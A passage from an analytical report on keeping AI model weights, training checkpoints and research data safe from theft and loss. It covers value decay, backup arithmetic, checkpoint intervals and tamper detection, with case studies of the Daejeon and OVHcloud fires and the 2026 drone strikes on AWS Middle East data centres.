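| Public text | Download it again, though some pages will have changed or disappeared | Little from the text, more from the owner's selection |
| Licensed collections, such as news archives | Ask the licensor for another copy, if the licence still allows it | The licence fee, but with a risk of being sued |
| Human ratings | Pay people to rate answers again | Material for training another model |
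| User records | Only from users who kept their own copies | Private and commercial secrets |
| Experiment logs | Repeat the experiments | Knowledge of what works and what fails |
| Unwritten know-how | Hire and train new people | Nothing from the files, but perhaps a great deal by hiring the staff |

Deciding what to keep is the expensive part of building a dataset from public text. *License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, notes that most training data belong to third parties, and that a model's answers don't reveal which works the developer chose or how it organised them. An owner short of storage should therefore save at least the list of sources and the programs that filtered them. Downloading everything again would not give quite the same collection, since the web now contains a lot of text written by AI. Denain and Wu mention such text as one possible reason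 Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude.

Experiment logs probably have the most value for their size. If final training runs took about half a billion of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024, the other $4.5 billion paid partly for knowledge of which ideas work. Much of that knowledge fits into tables, notes and code far smaller than a model. Companies know they must back up their weights, but a researcher may keep the notes on a single shared drive.

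A company can pay to collect new ratings, but it can't replace user records because they describe events that will not happen again. Neither money nor computing can recreate a customer's correspondence from last year or the customer data that Yandex declared lost in November.

Know-how that nobody has written down has no backup. For example, an engineer may remember why a training run became unstable and which setting fixed it. The owner can reduce the risk of losing this knowledge by having staff record it and by making sure that people at two sites can do the same job. The owner can keep the remaining know-how only by protecting and retaining the staff who have it.

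### How the value of weights falls

A model loses value when newer ones appear. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index ranks models by a single score that combines the results of many tests. GPT-4 held the top place for about a year, and no later model has led for nearly as long, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. OpenAI's o1 led for just over three months. Between February 2024 and July 2026 the lead changed 17 times, and half of the leading models kept it for about seven weeks or less.

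A model that is no longer the best still has value, but a thief loses most of the reason to steal it once a free model is as good. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have been an average of four months or 8 points behind the best closed ones since January 2026. But Epoch AI also finds that the top score rises by 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points take about seven months, so a lag of four to seven months is a safer assumption. Open models can also do paid work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

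A simple formula for the decline is:

V(t) = V₀ × 2^(−t/h)

V₀ is the value of the weights at release, t is the number of months since then, and h is the half-life, the number of months in which the value halves. One way to choose h is by how fast the cost of training an equally good model falls. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms improve efficiency threefold each year, while a dollar buys 1.35 times as much computing. Together these cut the cost by a factor of about 4 a year, so it halves every six months. Epoch AI's ranges for these estimates give a half-life of about four to nine months. Rolfes (2026), in the investor note *Anthropic*, puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months.

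Take a thief who steals a model on the day of its release, when training an equal one would cost $500 million. With a half-life of six months, the stolen copy is worth about $315 million after four months, $125 million after a year and $31 million after two years. The example assumes that:

- the thief would otherwise have trained an equal model, so the whole cost of training is a gain;
- the thief already has the machines to run the model;
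- the half-life stays at six months;
- no open model of the same quality appears.

The last assumption will probably fail first. If an open model catches up after four to seven months, the stolen copy immediately loses nearly all its value for ordinary work, because the thief could download the open model instead.

The cost of making an equally good model falls at the same rate for the owner, but the owner still has its customers. Rolfes points out that switching to another supplier remains troublesome even after a model's lead on benchmarks has faded. An owner can therefore keep earning money from a model that a thief would no longer bother to steal.

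### An open model, a dangerous model and an unfinished one

Moonshot has released the weights of Kimi K2.6 for anyone to download. If an attacker destroyed every copy the company held, it could get the weights back from its users. It would only have to check that nobody had altered the file, for instance by comparing its checksum, a short number computed from the contents, with one published earlier. Neither backups nor secrecy would add much protection for the weights, although Moonshot would still need to back up anything it hadn't released, such as its experiment logs. Anthropic agrees that open weights give customers greater control, and a customer who has a copy and the hardware can keep using the model after an attack on its developer.

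A secret model with dangerous capabilities is the opposite case. If the owner doesn't sell it, losing it interrupts no income, and the owner may even decide the world is safer without it. But its theft could harm a great many people. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own. Before releasing the model to the public, the company let partners use it to find and fix flaws. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before the model's release.

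Secrecy gave these partners a limited time to repair software before attackers could use a similar model. According to the blog post *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), Anthropic expected in June that many other companies might have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October the best open model was six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. A theft in the first week would erase nearly all of the defenders' head start, while a theft a year later might make little difference. The owner should therefore keep few copies and guard them most closely at first, perhaps in the kind of purpose-built facility that RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes. This reasoning applies less well to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, where defenders may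 need years rather than months.

The checkpoints from an unfinished training run become more valuable to their owner every day. If a 100-day run costs $5 million a day and an attacker destroys all the checkpoints on day 60, the owner loses 60 days and $300 million of work. Copying the checkpoints to another site once a day limits the loss to about one day and $5 million, provided the owner has another cluster on which to continue.

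A model in training probably becomes valuable to a thief much later than to its owner. A half-trained model may well be worse than one the thief could download for free. A thief with a large cluster could continue training from a full checkpoint, but would also need suitable training data and people who understand the run.

Security has to be ready before a training run starts, because the first checkpoints appear soon afterwards. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, to improve the security of its weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that no specific incident prompted the delay. Six weeks is nearly as long as a typical model stays in first place, so Anthropic evidently considers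 the risk of theft serious, even if part of the delay was for alignment.

### Whether ideas are worth more than weights

Algorithmic ideas arguably need closer guarding than weights. If final training runs take only 10 to 23 per cent of research computing, a competitor who knows what works can skip most of the remaining 77 to 90 per cent. The ideas also help with the next model, while stolen weights lose half their value in about six months. Anthropic plans to move more of its research into highly restricted computing clusters to protect its algorithmic secrets, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*.

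There is little evidence that learning from others saves so much. Companies that copy the leaders should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and they consider three companies too few for a firm conclusion.

A thief who has only the ideas behind a model still needs chips, data, staff and several months to train one. Running stolen weights takes far less hardware than training. Ideas are therefore probably worth more to a rival laboratory with its own large cluster, while weights are probably worth more to a sanctioned state or a criminal group without one.

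IAPS argues that even where the ideas are worth more, the owner may get better results from spending on the weights, because their size makes them easier to guard. A limit on outgoing data slows the theft of a large file, but it won't stop an employee from explaining a training method to a new employer. Many ideas also spread without theft, through publications and rumours. Restricting who knows the most important methods is still worthwhile, but it creates a risk that limits on weights do not, because the fewer people know a method, the more easily an attack on the staff could destroy that knowledge.

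## How stored models and data are made durable

Drives fail regularly in a large data centre, and any weights, checkpoints or data stored on only one drive can be lost with it. Keeping a file for years therefore requires storing redundant data and replacing whatever is lost each time a drive fails. Storage methods differ in how much extra space they need and which losses they can survive.

### Whole copies and coded fragments

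The simplest method is replication, in which the storage system writes the same file to several drives. When one drive fails, the system makes a new copy from a surviving one. The file is lost only if every copy fails before the repair is finished. Suppose there are three copies, each with a 1 in 100 chance of failing in that time. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.01³, or one in a million. However, the owner has to pay for three times as much storage as a single copy needs.

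Erasure coding splits a file into k pieces and computes n fragments from them, any k of which are enough to rebuild the file. For example, the numbers 3 and 2 can be stored as points on the line y = 3 + 2x. The line has heights 5, 7, 9 and 11 at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the system stores each height on a different drive. Two points determine a line, so any two of the four drives are enough to recover the 3 and the 2. In the same way, four numbers define a cubic curve, and if the system stores eight points on that curve, any four of them are enough to recover the data. Real systems repeat this for every few bytes of the file, using a form of arithmetic that keeps the numbers from growing.

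In the 4-of-8 code, each fragment is a quarter the size of the file, so eight fragments take up twice as much space as the file. The data are lost only if at least five fragments fail before repair. There are 56 ways to pick five fragments out of eight, so the chance that exactly five fail is 56 × 0.01⁵ × 0.99³, or 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Adding the much smaller chances of losing six, seven or eight gives a total of about 5.5 × 10⁻⁹.

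| Method | Storage for a 14-terabyte checkpoint | What destroys the data | Probability before repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies | 28 TB | Loss of both | 10⁻⁴ |
| Three copies | 42 TB | Loss of all three | 10⁻⁶ |
| Any 4 of 8 fragments | 28 TB | Loss of any five | 5.5 × 10⁻⁹ |

The 4-of-8 code is about 180 times safer than three copies and needs a third less storage. However, repair is slower because the system has to read four fragments, or 14 terabytes, to rebuild one 3.5-terabyte fragment. Doubling the repair speed roughly halves each part's chance of failing during a repair, which makes three copies about 8 times safer and the 4-of-8 code about 32 times safer.

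These figures hold only if the parts fail independently, but a fire or a missile can destroy many of them at once. An ordinary erasure code also does not hide the contents from a thief, but secret sharing does.

### What "eleven nines" means

Cloud providers make stored data durable for their customers and advertise that durability as a percentage. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon S3*, Amazon designs its standard object storage for 99.999999999 per cent durability and 99.99 per cent availability over a year. Akamai's *Data durability* gives the same durability figure for two of its own storage types. At that rate, a stored object has a 1 in 100 billion chance of being lost in a given year. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud, quotes Amazon's example of a customer who stores 10 million objects and loses one every 10,000 years on average. Amazon's availability target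 allows about 53 minutes a year in which customers cannot reach their data.

Eleven nines of durability is a design target for failures inside the storage system. Amazon uses checksums to find damaged data and then repairs it, and its standard storage class should survive the loss of an entire availability zone. AWS's *Storage classes* says the company spreads data over at least three zones by default. The cheaper One Zone class keeps everything in a single zone, so losing that zone can destroy the data.

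The target does not cover deletion. If a customer deletes a file by mistake, or an intruder deletes it with the customer's password, the system correctly removes every copy. Peter Imming, a product manager for the service, presented extra protections against accidental deletion and ransomware at Tech Field Day. The target can't reasonably cover war either. If an attack had a one in a million chance per year of destroying all the data in a region, the expected loss from such attacks alone would be 100,000 times the advertised rate.

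### How often to save a training run

Storage systems can protect training progress only once the training program has saved it in a checkpoint. The chips may have to wait while a checkpoint is written, but a failure wastes all the work done since the last checkpoint. The best interval between checkpoints minimises the total time lost to writing them and to repeating work after failures.

Let T be the time between checkpoints, C the time it takes to write one, and M the mean time between failures. Writing takes up a share C/T of the run. A failure happens once every M on average, typically halfway between two checkpoints, so it wastes T/2 of work, and the share of time lost this way is T/(2M). The total is:

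overhead = C/T + T/(2M)

A longer interval reduces the first term and increases the second. The sum is smallest where C/T² = 1/(2M), which gives:

T = √(2CM)

Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula. It assumes that failures occur at random and that C is much shorter than M. It leaves out restart time, which does not depend on the interval.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, and that GPU faults caused more than half of the stops. The average time between stops, M, was therefore about 3.1 hours, or 186 minutes. If a checkpoint takes one minute to write, the best interval is √(2 × 1 × 186), or about 19 minutes, and the overhead is a little over 10 per cent. Meta reported spending more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training, so each checkpoint probably delayed the chips by less than a minute.

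Larger clusters fail more often. If Llama 3 had run on 100,000 equally reliable GPUs instead of 16,384, the mean time between failures (M) would have fallen to about 30 minutes and the best interval between checkpoints to about 8 minutes. Writing checkpoints and repeating lost work would then have taken up a quarter of the run. More reliable chips would help. *TrainMover* (2024) cites a mean time between failures of 7.9 hours for a Meta job on only 1,024 GPUs, so each GPU in the Llama 3 cluster caused about a sixth as many stops as each GPU in that job. But most recent research tries to reduce the time each checkpoint takes (C).

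- *GoCkpt* (2025) describes a system that transfers the checkpoint during several training steps, so that the chips spend less time waiting.
- Han and colleagues place checkpoints in different tiers of storage according to the failures they must survive, from the crash of one GPU to the loss of a cluster. For models of up to 40 billion parameters, the whole process took less than 10 seconds. At Llama 3's failure rate, a C of 10 seconds would shorten the best interval to about 8 minutes and cut the overhead to about 4 per cent, although Llama 3 was ten times larger than these models.
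- Sun (2026), in *LayerCheck*, writes the layers of a model at different times, because some change more than others. This made checkpoints up to 22.6 times smaller in total during post-training, the shorter training that follows the main run. After a failure, the program has to assemble the model from layers of different ages.

Smaller runs can save less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a run on 504 GPUs that failed once every 56 hours and needed 18 to 32 seconds per checkpoint. The formula gives a best interval of 45 to 60 minutes. The operators first saved about every 2.2 hours and spent 2 to 3 per cent of the time repeating lost work. They later shortened the interval to 81.5 minutes, which cut the total time lost to 1.82 per cent, against a theoretical minimum of 1.72 per cent. An owner therefore gains little from finding the exact best interval if the chosen one is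 reasonably close.

Spare hardware also helps a run restart quickly. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week in a 480-GPU run. The team kept four spare servers ready, swapped one in after each failure and resumed from the latest checkpoint.

*The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, spent 97 per cent of the time on useful training over three months on 9,600 GPUs. The paper also reports 38,236 explicit failures in that period, or more than 400 a day. With only 3 per cent of the time lost, either most of these failures did not stop the run or the count includes other jobs. ByteDance also found 5,948 implicit failures, which raise no error message. It detects them from signs such as sudden jumps in the model's error, but by then a fault may already have corrupted the training. The newest checkpoint is therefore not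 always usable, so an owner should keep several older ones.

### When the whole site is gone

Training programs usually save checkpoints to storage in the same data centre because writing there is fastest. Those checkpoints help after a chip fails, but not after an attack that destroys the building. Training must then resume from the last checkpoint stored elsewhere, called the recovery point, and the owner loses all work done since. A run that saves every 19 minutes on site but sends a copy off site only once a day can lose more than a day's work.

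Transferring a full 14-terabyte checkpoint over a connection of 100 gigabits per second takes about 19 minutes. Training continues during the transfer, and a partial copy is useless if the site is destroyed, so the owner can lose at most the training time between two remote copies plus the time it takes to transfer one. The table applies this to the $5-million-a-day run from the previous section.

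| Remote copy | Connection | Transfer time | Most work lost | Cost of that work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once a day | 10 Gb/s | 3.1 hours | 27.1 hours | $5.6 million |
| Once a day | 100 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 24.3 hours | $5.1 million |
| Once an hour | 100 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 79 minutes | $270,000 |
| Every 20 minutes | 100 Gb/s | 19 minutes | 39 minutes | $130,000 |

The faster connection makes little difference for a daily copy. It mainly lets the owner send copies more often. The schedule in the last row would keep the connection busy almost all the time, and real connections rarely run at full speed, so hourly copies are a more realistic goal.

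Recovery time is how long it takes to resume work. It depends mostly on whether the owner has machines elsewhere. South Korea's government set targets for both after a fire in 2025 shut down a data centre with 709 of its systems. The country's National AI Strategy Committee (2026), in *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향*, proposed four classes:

| Class | Example | Recovery time | Recovery point | What the second site has |
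|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Resident register | At most 1 hour | No loss | A full system, always running |
| A2 | Disease control | 3 to 12 hours | A few minutes | A system on standby, often smaller |
| A3 | Budget and accounts | 1 to 5 days | A few minutes | An up-to-date copy of the data |
| A4 | Agencies' websites | No target | No target | A stored backup |

An A3 system may stay offline for five days but may lose only a few minutes of data. This seems to be because copying data costs much less than running a second site. In the 2026 budget, the committee lists 212 billion won for 13 systems that run at two sites at once, and 94 billion won for 121 systems that copy only their data. That is about 16.3 billion won per system compared with 0.8 billion, although the 13 may also be larger. The difference should be even greater for an AI company, whose second site would need thousands of idle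 accelerators. Most laboratories can afford to limit data loss to an hour's worth (the recovery point), but only a few could afford to resume a large training run within an hour (the recovery time).

### Copies that an attacker cannot change

Replication copies harmful changes as well as useful ones. If ransomware encrypts the original files, a replica updated in real time becomes unreadable seconds later. The owner therefore also needs some copies that don't update with the original.

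One option is to keep old versions of files, which Amazon's storage can do when someone overwrites them. AWS's *Resilience in Amazon S3* describes a stricter setting called Object Lock, which prevents anyone from deleting or overwriting a file for a fixed time or indefinitely. A locked copy stays online, so the owner can restore it quickly. But the lock is software, so it does not protect the drives from fire.

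An offline copy is kept on a tape or drive that is disconnected from every network. An intruder who controls all of the owner's accounts can't erase it without physically reaching it. Offline copies are usually older and take longer to restore than online copies, and they are exposed whenever someone connects them for an update. An owner can reduce that risk by alternating between two sets of drives so that one is always disconnected.

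The owner also has to know whether a copy is still genuine. An ordinary checksum can detect accidental damage, but a skilled attacker can alter a file without changing its checksum. A cryptographic hash is a stronger kind of checksum, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single weight gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

To detect changes to a checkpoint, the training program computes the file's hash when it saves it. The owner stores the hash where the people and programs with access to the checkpoints cannot change it. If the hash is in the same folder as the checkpoint, an intruder can replace both. Before anyone loads the file, another program computes the hash again and compares it with the stored one.

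A matching hash proves only that the file has not changed since someone computed the hash. If an attacker altered the weights or the training data before that, the hash will match the altered file. Backups don't help either if the owner deletes the clean ones before noticing the change. For example, suppose an owner makes a backup every night and deletes each one after 30 days. If an attacker tampers with the model on day 10 and the owner notices on day 45, the oldest remaining backup is from day 15, so every remaining backup contains the change.

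Backups therefore have to go back further than the longest time tampering is likely to go unnoticed. The owner can save space by keeping fewer of the older copies. Seven daily, four weekly and twelve monthly copies of a 14-terabyte checkpoint take up 322 terabytes before replication, while a year of daily copies takes up more than 5,000. Even with good backups, the owner of a training run that has been tampered with must repeat all the work done since the last clean checkpoint, so slow detection wastes training time.

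### The fire in Daejeon

On 26 September 2025 a fire broke out at the South Korean government's data centre in Daejeon. Workers were moving lithium-ion batteries from the server rooms to the basement because the centre had recognised the danger of keeping them near the servers. A year later, state auditors found that the workers had switched off only one of the eight breakers on the battery racks and had not properly insulated the cables, according to Kim's article for the news agency Newspim, *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*.

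The fire burnt out one server room, but all 709 systems at the centre stopped because the operators had to shut down the whole building. Cleaning took weeks, and according to the National AI Strategy Committee, workers did not finish removing dust from eight storage units in a neighbouring room until 17 October. The government restored 693 systems in Daejeon by mid-November and moved the other 16 to Daegu, finishing on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

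The largest known permanent loss was G-Drive, an online drive where officials kept their work files. Government Technology's *How much government data was lost in a data center fire* reports that the drive had 125,000 users and lost 858 terabytes. The government had no backup, allegedly because the drive was too large. That is a weak reason, because a 100-gigabit-per-second connection can copy 858 terabytes in about 19 hours, and a 10-gigabit-per-second one can do it in about eight days. Later backups only have to copy new and changed files.

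News reports differ on the cause of the loss. ZDNet Korea's *3000억 DR 시장 열린다"…정부, KT·삼성SDS·NHN '3축' 앞세워 개편 나서나* (2026) attributes it to backup equipment kept in the same place as the servers and remote copying that did not work properly. Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*, which covers the government's assessment a week after the fire, reports that nobody had made a backup. That account is probably more reliable for G-Drive, but the auditors found that 237 of 690 backup facilities were in the same server room as the original. In some cases the fire destroyed both.

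Only 54 of the 709 systems had any disaster recovery arrangement, and the centre used just seven of these after the fire. It also had no order of priority for restoring systems. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that staff began with the most heavily damaged rooms rather than the most important systems. As a result, 12 of the 58 top-priority systems took more than three weeks to restore.

The centre valued its damage at 59.7 billion won, or 107 billion if it had to buy everything new. Experts commissioned by the auditors estimated it at 351.1 billion. That figure includes social costs, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026), so the interruption probably cost the country more than the equipment did. The newspaper also reports that an official had refused a fire inspection because the server rooms were a security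 zone. The security restrictions therefore excluded inspectors who might have noticed the danger.

In October 2026 the South Korean government announced that it would restore its 76 most important systems within an hour of a disaster. It also plans to copy 121 Daejeon systems to a centre in Gongju in real time. In February it had planned to finish this by the end of 2026, but the deadline is now the first half of 2027, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*.

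### The fire in Strasbourg

The OVHcloud fire of March 2021 also began in power equipment. *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022), by BEA-RI, the French bureau that investigates industrial accidents, describes nearly simultaneous fires in batteries and in an inverter, part of the emergency power supply. The rooms had smoke detectors but no automatic extinguishers. Firefighters arrived 24 minutes after the alarm, but cutting the site's electricity took a long time, and the nearby water supply was limited. The fire destroyed one building and four of the twelve rooms in the next.

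The OVHcloud fire took about 3.6 million websites offline at the peak of the outage. OVHcloud said that many of the customers who lost data had not bought its optional backup, according to BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation*. But France Bati Courtage, a network of home-renovation brokers that depends almost entirely on its websites, had bought the backup and lost its data as well. Its contract promised a daily backup, replicated three times and "physically isolated" from the server.

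On 3 April, more than three weeks after the fire, OVHcloud told the customer that the backup was also lost. All three replicas had been in the same building as the server. OVHcloud argued in court that the customer had bought only a "local backup". The Tribunal de commerce de Lille Métropole (2023), in its *Jugement du 26 janvier 2023*, rejected this argument at first instance. It cited a document on backup policy that OVHcloud had submitted, which recommends keeping at least one of three copies at another site.

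The three replicas protected the customer against a broken drive, as the arithmetic above suggests, but against a fire in that building they gave no more protection than one copy. France Bati Courtage rebuilt its websites from old copies it had kept itself, so it lost only its latest data and updates. Data Center Dynamics' *Clearing the smoke when fire strikes* reports that OVHcloud later announced free backups and off-site storage, much as Yandex switched on backups by default after its own losses.

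### Restore drills

France Bati Courtage learned where its backup was stored only when it needed it. A restore drill finds such problems earlier. The owner acts as if the original were gone and tries to resume work using only the copies. This tests whether the files are readable and complete, whether the passwords and encryption keys are still available, and how long recovery takes.

Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, a state-owned energy company, tests its second computing site by cutting all power to its headquarters without warning. It built the site after an earthquake and a typhoon, and aims to recover within four hours. The National AI Strategy Committee recommended this example to other agencies, and since April 2026 those with a recovery system have had to hold a live drill at least once a year. The company told the committee that such drills interrupt normal service, so they happen only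 if the head of the organisation supports them.

The Daejeon centre's fire drills were poor, lasting about ten minutes and not including a battery fire. In 2024 the centre wrote instructions for handling a battery fire, but they stayed on one employee's computer. The instructions required staff to cut the power to the server room promptly and give firefighters waterproof covers for the equipment, but when the fire broke out, the staff did neither.

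An AI company can test its checkpoints without interrupting other work. Engineers pick a random checkpoint from the remote site, check its hash and load it on machines that did not write it. They then train for a few hundred steps on the same data as the original run and compare the model's error with the error logged in that run. Small differences are normal because large clusters do not always add numbers in the same order, but a sudden jump suggests that part of the saved state is missing or damaged. The test should also use only the remote copies of the code, training data and keys, since a checkpoint is useless if the program that reads it was lost with the original site.

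## Why redundancy that survives accidents can fail under attack

Three copies in three buildings are very safe if the buildings fail independently, meaning that losing one doesn't make losing another more likely. That assumption is reasonable for worn-out drives and most fires, but it fails in a war, because an attacker who knows that a service runs from three buildings can aim at all three.

### Independent failures and common causes

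AWS describes its availability zones as physically separated and isolated. TechChannel, a trade publication, quotes a specialist who thinks several zones are very unlikely to fail together, although a natural or man-made disaster could affect a whole region.

Suppose each of three zones holds a full copy of the data and has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing it for good. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies in the same year is one in a million, as in the earlier example of three drives. Now add a 2 per cent chance per year of a war that destroys each zone with a probability of one half. All three zones are lost in one such war out of eight, so the yearly chance of losing everything becomes about:

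0.02 × 0.5³ = 0.0025

That is 0.25 per cent, about 2,500 times the earlier figure. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one event disables several supposedly independent parts at once.

The war raises each zone's risk of failing only from 1 to about 2 per cent a year. An engineer who knew this but still assumed that the zones fail independently would put the chance of losing all three in a year at 0.02³, or eight in a million, which is about 300 times too low. Most of the danger comes from the zones failing together, which an owner can't discover by studying one zone at a time.

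The table applies the same assumptions to other arrangements. It also assumes that the war does not reach the distant country.

| Arrangement | What destroys the data | Yearly chance, accidents only | Yearly chance with the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies in three zones of one region | Loss of all three zones | 0.0001% | 0.25% |
| Coded fragments in the same zones, able to survive the loss of one | Loss of any two zones | 0.03% | 1% |
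| Four copies in four zones of one region | Loss of all four zones | 0.000001% | 0.125% |
| Two copies in one region and one in a distant country | Loss of all three sites | 0.0001% | 0.005% |

Adding a fourth copy in a nearby zone makes the data 100 times safer against accidents but only twice as safe once war is possible. Moving one of the three existing copies abroad instead makes the data about 50 times safer.

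The 2 per cent and the one half are illustrative, but even if war were ten times less likely, the risk of losing all three nearby copies would still be about 250 times the risk from accidents alone. The calculation may also be too optimistic, because it assumes that in a war each zone survives or fails independently, whereas an attacker can see which zones still work and strike those next. If the attacker always succeeded, the chance of losing all three would equal the chance of war.

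All the zones in an Amazon region lie within 100 kilometres of each other, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026). The same drones could therefore reach all of them.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), has nine sites in the Middle East, three each in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain and Israel, according to The National. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states with American bases, including the UAE and Bahrain. A customer who kept one copy of their data in each country would have had all three copies in countries under attack.

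On 1 March, unidentified objects struck an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire. Emergency crews cut the power to the site and its generators, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*. According to Amazon's posts, collected in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), the zone mec1-az2 was without power, but the company's object storage, S3, kept working normally, as Amazon had designed it to.

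The next morning the zone mec1-az3 lost power too. Many attempts to store or read data in S3 then failed. Customers couldn't start new virtual machines anywhere in the region, although those already running in the remaining zone, mec1-az1, kept working. One zone in Bahrain lost power the same day.

Amazon at first blamed a "localized power issue". Late on 2 March it disclosed that drones had directly struck two of its UAE sites and that a nearby strike had damaged a third, in Bahrain, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted the power supply. Water from fire suppression, which can ruin servers that the blast and flames did not reach, caused further damage.

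One healthy zone out of three was not enough for many databases. They keep a copy in each zone and accept a change only if a majority of the copies, called a quorum, confirms it. Without this rule, two zones that had lost contact with each other could accept conflicting changes. But a single surviving copy can't form a majority, so the database stops accepting changes. ClickHouse, a database company that used Amazon's UAE region, reported that its clusters there had lost their quorum. It moved its customers elsewhere and no longer offers the region.

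By 3 March Amazon had improved S3 enough for customers to store new files and read them back, but full access to older files still depended on repairing the damaged sites. The web console that customers use to manage their systems had also failed when they needed it to move those systems elsewhere, so Amazon prioritised restoring the tools for backup and migration.

| Date in 2026 | UAE | Bahrain |
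|---|---|---|
| 1–2 March | Two of three zones fail | One of three zones fails |
| Late March to April | Two zones still impaired | Another zone fails and the region goes offline |
| 30 April | Amazon expects repairs to take several months | Amazon expects repairs to take several months |
| 15 September | Amazon gives up on data held only in mec1-az2 | Amazon gives up on data held only in the region |

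### Who moved in time

Customers in Bahrain had a few weeks' warning because only one zone failed at first. On 3 March, Amazon urged them to copy their data to another region and linked to a script for doing so, according to the posts in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Later that month, Amazon said in *AWS Bahrain Region disrupted by ongoing conflict* that many customers were already running their applications from other parts of the world.

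The disruption of another Bahrain zone made the region unavailable. Amazon dates this disruption to April, but two of its customers recorded trouble earlier. The networking company Alkira noticed faults in a further zone on 23 March, according to its *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies, reported on 26 March that nobody could modify its Bahrain clusters. By 1 April it could neither move them nor restore their backups, according to its *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026). Customers therefore probably had about three weeks to copy their data safely. Those reassured by Amazon's early estimate that repairs would need "at least a day" may have missed that chance.

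MongoDB had expected customers with databases in several regions to notice little or nothing. Customers with databases only in the UAE region could lose all access, and their backups there were also impaired. *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026), from Kong, a company that manages traffic between programs, shows the same dependence on one region. On 2 April, Kong declared an indefinite outage in its Middle East region and told customers to move to Europe, Australia, India or the United States.

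At the end of April, Amazon suspended billing for the damaged regions, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026). Its status page still listed 37 disrupted services in the UAE, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026). Even so, some customers' systems ran normally. Amazon advised customers to move everything they could still reach and restore the rest from remote backups, according to heise online's *After drone attack*.

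On 15 September Amazon said it could not restore data "hosted exclusively" in mec1-az2 or in the Bahrain region. Its notice, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, said the damage in Bahrain had "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand". Most Bahrain customers had left before the region went offline. Amazon helped the others restart elsewhere from backups or find ways to work without the missing data.

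The full UAE notice, in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*, gives no figure for the number of customers or amount of data affected. Its list of affected zones includes mec1-az1, which had worked normally on 2 March. Amazon was also still trying to recover "regional resources", which presumably include files that its standard storage had spread across all three zones. Even customers who had avoided relying on a single zone may therefore have waited more than six months for some of their data.

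Amazon has given no completion date for its repairs in the UAE. It promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*.

### Amazon's statements and Iran's claims

Iran's Fars News Agency said that the March strike in Bahrain was deliberate and had a military purpose. Amazon has not confirmed this, and Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the company declined to comment.

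The evidence for a further strike in Bahrain on 1 April is partial. The country's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack, but did not name the company. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that the strike had damaged Amazon's operations (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility for an attack on an Amazon building. They had threatened Amazon and other American technology companies the day before the strike (Daily Sabah, *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain*).

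In July the Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the central infrastructure of the Bahrain site. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles* attributes the claim to Iranian state media. Amazon did not confirm the strike on its status page, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026).

Amazon's September notices are good evidence that the data are gone, since the admission can only hurt its business, but they don't show which strike caused the loss. The Bahrain region had already been offline for about three months by July, so a July attack can't have caused the outage. The July attack could have destroyed drives that engineers still hoped to recover, or they may have found that the earlier damage was worse than it looked.

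### Why customers keep everything in one place

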